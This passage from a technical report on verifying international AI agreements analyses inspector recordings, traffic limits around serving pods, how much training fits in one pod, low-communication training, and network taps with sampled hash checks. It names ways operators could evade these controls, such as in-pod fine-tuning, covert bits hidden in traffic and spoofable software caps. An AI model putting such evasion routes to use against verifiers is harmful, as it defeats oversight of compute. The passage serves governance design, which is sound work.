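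How often inspectors would have to return depends on how much a workload can change before its readings no longer match the recordings. Scher and Thiergart expect to need new recordings for each new type of workload with a distinct signature, but leave the question of how broad a type can be to future experiments. For instance, they ask whether Llama 3 70B has a similar signature on 16 H100s and on 128.

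For power readings from a single chip, it might. For traffic between servers it probably would not, unless each replica is the same size in both cases. The earlier calculations suggest which changes would matter:

| Change | Effect on traffic between servers | New recording needed |
|---|---|---|
| More users or longer prompts | Larger transfers, longer steps | No, if the first recording covered a wide range of loads |
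| Different topics | Different experts are busy | Probably not |
| Update that leaves exchanges between chips as they were | None | No |
| New model | Different number and size of exchanges | Yes |
| Different number of chips per replica | Different groups and amounts | Yes |
| Fewer bytes per number in transfers | Smaller transfers | Probably |
| Separating prefill from decode, or attention from experts | New connections between machines | Yes |

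Operators make the larger of these changes fairly often. DeepSeek cut its decode replicas from 320 chips to 144 within a few months of publishing the first figure. An operator with a handful of models might need new recordings every month or two. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, customers used 57 models in four months. If only a quarter of those were new, inspectors would have had to record almost one new model a week, even if no layouts changed.

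Each set of recordings also has to be tested. If replicas behave independently, a service with 24 identical ones would take 21 hours to accumulate the 504 test hours calculated earlier. But a single day may not be typical, as Kimpson's false alarms on decode from other days suggest.

Inspectors could record each new version on a test replica before the operator installs it everywhere, so that the service never runs without a valid reference, but they would need to see the code each time. Scher and Thiergart would limit the risk of leaks by housing inspectors on site, restricting their contact with their home country, and showing them the model only with harmless inputs. The proposal's main attraction is that the operator reveals its code only for short periods, and an operator who changes its serving software every few weeks would lose most of that benefit.

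## Whether a traffic limit drawn around each model replica still works

An interconnect limit would spare inspectors most of these repeat visits, because the verifier doesn't have to recognize anything that happens inside a pod. DeepSeek's 144 decode chips can each send 18 GB/s to other servers in the same pod. DeepSeek can also change its software without affecting the limit, as long as the replica still fits in its pod. Replicas that serve users never exchange gradients, whereas ordinary data-parallel training would have to send the whole model's gradients out of every pod after every step. For DeepSeek-V3, those gradients total 1.342 TB, which would take 124 days to send once at the 1 Mb/s limit suggested in 2024.

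Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that traffic limits are a promising way to verify AI agreements, and Scher and Thiergart rate their feasibility as high, estimating less than two years of development. Large serving replicas don't undermine the basic argument for these limits, but they make the boundary harder to choose. A pod has to hold a whole replica, and a larger pod can do more training without sending anything across the boundary.

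### How much training fits inside one pod

A pod's training compute is its peak speed, times the share of that speed the operator achieves, times the length of the run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists 162 PFLOP/s for the 72 chips of a GB200 NVL72 in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.25 PFLOP/s per chip. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ of them.) Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example of utilization in training. At that rate, a 72-chip pod performs

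162 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a year. The table repeats the calculation for other pods, using the speeds in Rahman's paper.

| Pod | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s (2024 proposal) | 127 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 228 days | 6.3 years |
| 72 GB200s | 162 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 179 days | 4.9 years |
| 144 GB200s | 324 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 89 days | 2.4 years |
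| 320 GB200s | 720 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 40 days | 1.1 years |
| CloudMatrix384 | 230 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 126 days | 3.4 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod, 8,960 chips | 4,113 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 days | 70 days |

According to Rahman, an international agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing laws set higher thresholds and impose duties rather than a ban. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

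Every pod in the table can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, even the 128 H100s of the original proposal. With 144 GB200s, an operator could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) in about ten months. One GB200 rack also has enough memory (13.8 TB) to train a model with several hundred billion parameters. A traffic limit around pods of these sizes therefore can't by itself enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

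The limit works much better against the largest runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would occupy 72 GB200s for 32 years or 320 of them for seven. The margin is smaller if the operator trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed in Rahman's figures. If it also doubles the GB200's speed and utilization stays at 40%, 320 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 200 days.

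A pod of 35 GB200s would perform just under 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Fu and colleagues got the most tokens per GPU from groups of 16 or 32 of these chips, so a small pod might lose little throughput per GPU for models of 229 to 397 billion parameters, the sizes they tested. Larger models may need more chips to run economically.

An operator could also train for longer than a year. Rahman calculates that, at the current rate of progress, a run can usefully last about 4.5 months before a competitor who starts later, with better hardware and software and more money, overtakes it. Under an agreement that greatly slowed progress, that limit would be about 740 days, and the largest pod that stays below 10²⁴ FLOP would shrink from 35 chips to 17.

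An agreement should define pods by total computing speed because the number of chips is a poor measure of their size. CloudMatrix384 has more than five times as many chips as an NVL72 but is only 1.4 times as fast. A whole TPU v5p pod could perform more computation in a year than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a traffic limit drawn around it would stop very little. Operators would have to divide systems that large.

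### Serving traffic between pods

The calculations behind the cap allowed for text and occasional loading of model weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their experiments did not account for KV caching, and current services can send far more than text between replicas.

**Prefill and decode on separate machines.** By the earlier estimates, one of DeepSeek's 32-chip prefill replicas sends 9 to 21 GB/s of KV cache to the decode machines, at least 70,000 times the suggested cap. The simplest fix is to put both phases in one pod. DeepSeek's published averages imply about three prefill replicas for every decode replica, so a balanced pod would need about 250 H800s. That pod could perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, 1.7 times as much as the 144 decode chips alone. Newer hardware may not require a larger pod, since the largest configuration in the *ISER-MoE* tests had five prefill replicas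 and one decode replica on 56 chips in a single rack.

The verifier could instead allow fast traffic from prefill pods to decode pods and keep the cap in the other direction. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, adjusted to each pod's claimed workload. Data-parallel training needs updates to travel both ways, so this would weaken the limit less than a fast two-way link would, provided that no other fast route leads back. The operator would lose DualPath's reverse route and have to recompute the cache for answers the decode machines wrote earlier in a conversation. Ordinary transfer protocols also send acknowledgments back to the sender, and engineers would have to fit these under the cap.

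A KV cache store that every pod can read and write at full speed is harder to allow under the traffic limit, because it connects the pods to each other. Giving each pod its own store avoids this. Storage servers contain no accelerators, so they enlarge the pod without adding training compute, and a terabyte of ordinary memory holds the DeepSeek-V3 cache for about 14 million tokens. The operator would have to duplicate popular documents across pods and send returning users to the same pod. Returning to the same pod matters most for coding agents, whose prompts consist almost entirely of text already in the cache. The operator could load caches for common prompt beginnings, such as a company's standard instructions, into every pod at a scheduled time.

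A scheduled exception to the traffic limit works well for loading weights. DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights take about 13 seconds to load at 400 Gb/s, so the full-speed periods in the 2024 proposal, perhaps one every 48 hours, could be very short. To keep out training updates, these periods should allow only checked data going into the pod.

At the failure rate cited earlier, a replica of 320 chips would stop about every 25 hours on average, at unpredictable times, and the operator might have to reload the weights. The pod should therefore keep a copy of the weights in its own storage.

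**Expert rebalancing.** About every ten minutes, DeepSeek checks which experts need extra copies. Replacing all 32 extra copies in every layer of a prefill replica would move about 82 GB, which would take more than a week over a 1 Mb/s link. But if the whole replica sits inside the pod, the new copies can come from other chips or the pod's own storage, so nothing has to cross the boundary.

| Traffic | Larger pod | One-way allowance | Scheduled exception | Cost to the limit |
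|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill to decode | Yes | Yes, toward decode | No, transfers follow requests | More training compute per pod, or a fast link whose direction the verifier must enforce |
| Shared KV caches | Yes, with a store in each pod | No, if pods both read and write | Only for common prompt beginnings | Little with separate stores, high with one shared store |
| Weight loading | No, new weights still come from outside | Yes, into the pod | Yes | Small if the verifier checks the weights |
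| Expert rebalancing | Yes, if it holds the whole replica | Not needed | Too infrequent | None beyond the size of the replica |

None of these services requires a fast two-way connection between pods. The traffic limit mostly means larger pods and some duplicated storage and computation. These drawbacks could grow if the KV-cache networks that researchers have proposed between data centers become common, because their value comes from letting many replicas share what one has computed.

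### Training that needs less communication

An operator could also try to train across the boundary with methods that exchange updates rarely and in compressed form. Rahman simulated this for many small sites connected over the internet, each with at most the computing speed of 16 H100s. The simulated network could pass all three compute thresholds, but the cost rose steeply with the size of the run. Over 100 Mb/s connections, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP cost about three times as much as in a single cluster.

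In the simulation, slower connections raised the cost of the hardware needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP from $30.7 million at 100 Mb/s to $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.79 billion at 10 Mb/s. This supports a strict cap, and 1 Mb/s is well below the slowest connection simulated. But 10 Mb/s is the upper end of the default range that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend. The costs do not apply directly to pods in a data center, because a GB200 rack is about ten times as fast as a simulated site, so an operator would need fewer racks than sites for the same training.

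Rahman's view that bandwidth caps are ineffective concerns the internet connections of hidden sites. A regulator can't audit every broadband customer, but inspectors can examine the cables in a declared data center. For hidden sites, Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing speed of unregistered hardware.

Distributed training also gets less out of each operation. The 10²⁶ FLOP run that Rahman simulated would produce a model only about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with little loss of quality.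 Scher and Thiergart had assumed hundredfold compression, partly based on a fine-tuning experiment. That assumption has held up in pre-training and may have been slightly too cautious.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a low-communication method called DiLoCo on their two-node cluster. Traffic between the nodes fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining exchanges still reached 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the proposed alarm threshold of 1 MB/s.

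Their figures also give a rough estimate of a hard cap's effect. At about 2 GB/s, the ordinary run would have taken about 1.4 hours to send its 10 TB. Sending 100 GB would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s, about 20 times as long, and more than nine days at 1 Mb/s, about 160 times as long. Only the stricter cap would achieve the hundredfold slowdown the 2024 proposal aimed for, and stronger compression would weaken either cap. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives a more optimistic estimate for the company's own design of traffic-limited pods. It estimates that training across them would be at least 350 times less efficient than normal, and probably 1,000 times or more with standard methods.

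#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because it consists largely of inference. If the machines that generate text for it sit in separate pods, a cap delays the new weights they need after each update. At 1 Mb/s, DeepSeek-V3's weights would take 62 days to arrive. If a scheduled exception to the cap came every 48 hours, the machines would get new weights only that often, whereas training normally updates the weights much more frequently.

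A traffic limit around a pod has no effect on reinforcement learning that runs entirely inside it. The agreement proposed in 2025 would ban fine-tuning, presumably including reinforcement learning, above 10²³ FLOP. A pod of 72 GB200s reaches that amount in 18 days at 40% utilization, or 36 days at the 20% that Scher and Thiergart give as an example for inference. A pod small enough to prevent large pre-training runs could therefore still be used to break the fine-tuning rule.

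Scher and Thiergart raise the related concern that developers may eventually use most of their training compute to generate text for training later models. A limit has to let text through, and at 17 bits per token, a 1 Mb/s link carries about five billion tokens a day. The limit would still apply to the final training run, but most of the computation would be inference and would therefore look like serving.

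Besides their doubts about reinforcement learning, Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that developers use many chips for experiments rather than final training runs. Some of these experiments would fit inside a pod.

### Limits and network taps

A limit depends only on how much data crosses the boundary and how fast. A network tap copies the traffic so that the verifier can check its content. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every connection between a data center and the outside world. Their method works as follows:

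1. A device at the edge of the data center computes a hash of all incoming and outgoing data. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the data, but which changes if the data change.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
3. The verifier later selects some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure computing facility.
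4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks whether it produces the recorded output, without showing the data to the verifier.

The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, a verifier making 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the data center handles.

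The design depends on details such as what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from whole packets to the payload alone. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators rarely keep packet headers for long, so they could not reproduce a hash of the whole packet later.

Taps can also go inside the data center. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe them as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The taps would record a random sample of the data that racks, servers or even individual chips send each other, and the verifier would compare it with the declared workload. Capturing all traffic between chips would require redesigning the hardware around them. Taps farther away capture less, and they are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted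 or the operator provides the keys.

#### A wide expert-parallel replica

A verifier learns quite different things from limits and from taps when a replica spreads its experts over many chips. In DeepSeek's layout with 144 H800s on 18 servers, the expert traffic runs between servers. On an NVL72, that traffic can stay on copper links inside the rack, where simple optical taps can't read it.

| Mechanism | Replica on 18 servers | Replica inside an NVL72 rack |
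|---|---|---|
| Limit around the pod | Little data leaves the pod; no information about the work inside | Same |
| Tap at the edge of the data center | Requests and answers, which the verifier can check by rerunning the model | Same |
| Tap on the storage network | Weights, training data and stored caches | Same, if they come from outside the rack |
| Tap between servers or racks | Samples of token data and expert results; gradients, if the chips are training | Only traffic that leaves the rack |

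For the replica on 18 servers, a verifier could use a tap to tell whether the traffic comes from serving or training, which byte counters can't show. Token data recorded between two experts' servers should match what the declared model computes for a declared request, while gradients would match nothing in a declared serving job. The verifier would not need to know where one replica ends and the next begins, whereas a traffic limit works only if that boundary is in the right place.

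At 18 GB/s per chip, the 144 chips send 2.6 TB per second, or more than 200 petabytes per day, so the operator couldn't store it all. Cankaya therefore proposes randomly sampling the traffic in this part of the network. A sample of one millionth of the traffic would still come to about 220 GB per day.

Checking the samples is also difficult, because a rerun may produce slightly different numbers, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. Cankaya suggests either storing the sampled data or recording conditions such as the batch size so that the operator can repeat the computation exactly, but considers the second option more speculative. Exact repetition would probably be especially hard for a wide replica, because many chips with changing batches contribute to each answer.

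A tap at the edge avoids these problems but gives only indirect evidence about the work inside. Cankaya and colleagues explain that it aims to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building, rather than directly preventing the run. Cankaya estimates that someone could still hide about 100 bits per second in the traffic, but nobody has tested this figure against real data-center traffic. At that rate, moving the weights of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 1,700 years, compared with 62 days through a 1 Mb/s limit. If the operator instead used the secret model to answer users, rerunning the declared model could reveal that the answers came from a different one.

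A limit can't detect such a substitution because serving one model looks the same as serving another, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as a disadvantage. But a limit is simpler and reveals less about the operator's work. They estimate that engineers could set up a software version in a couple of person-weeks, but call their own prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the machines and the reports. A version that works against a determined state would need the physical switches and inspections of the 2024 proposal.

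Cankaya puts the hardware cost of edge taps at less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Taps on the internal computing network would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5%, depending on how close they are to the chips. Similar devices already record trades at stock exchanges, but operators have not used them on the internal networks of AI data centers at this scale.

Tapping a rack's copper links would require help from the makers of the switches or signal amplifiers, and Cankaya expects verifiers to rely more on taps at the edge and on the storage network as racks grow. A traffic limit needs no access to the copper links, and the rack is an obvious boundary for it. But larger racks also have more compute for training. Cankaya mentions NVIDIA's planned NVL576 as the next step. If each of its 576 processors were only as fast as a GB200, one system could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is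 above the EU threshold.
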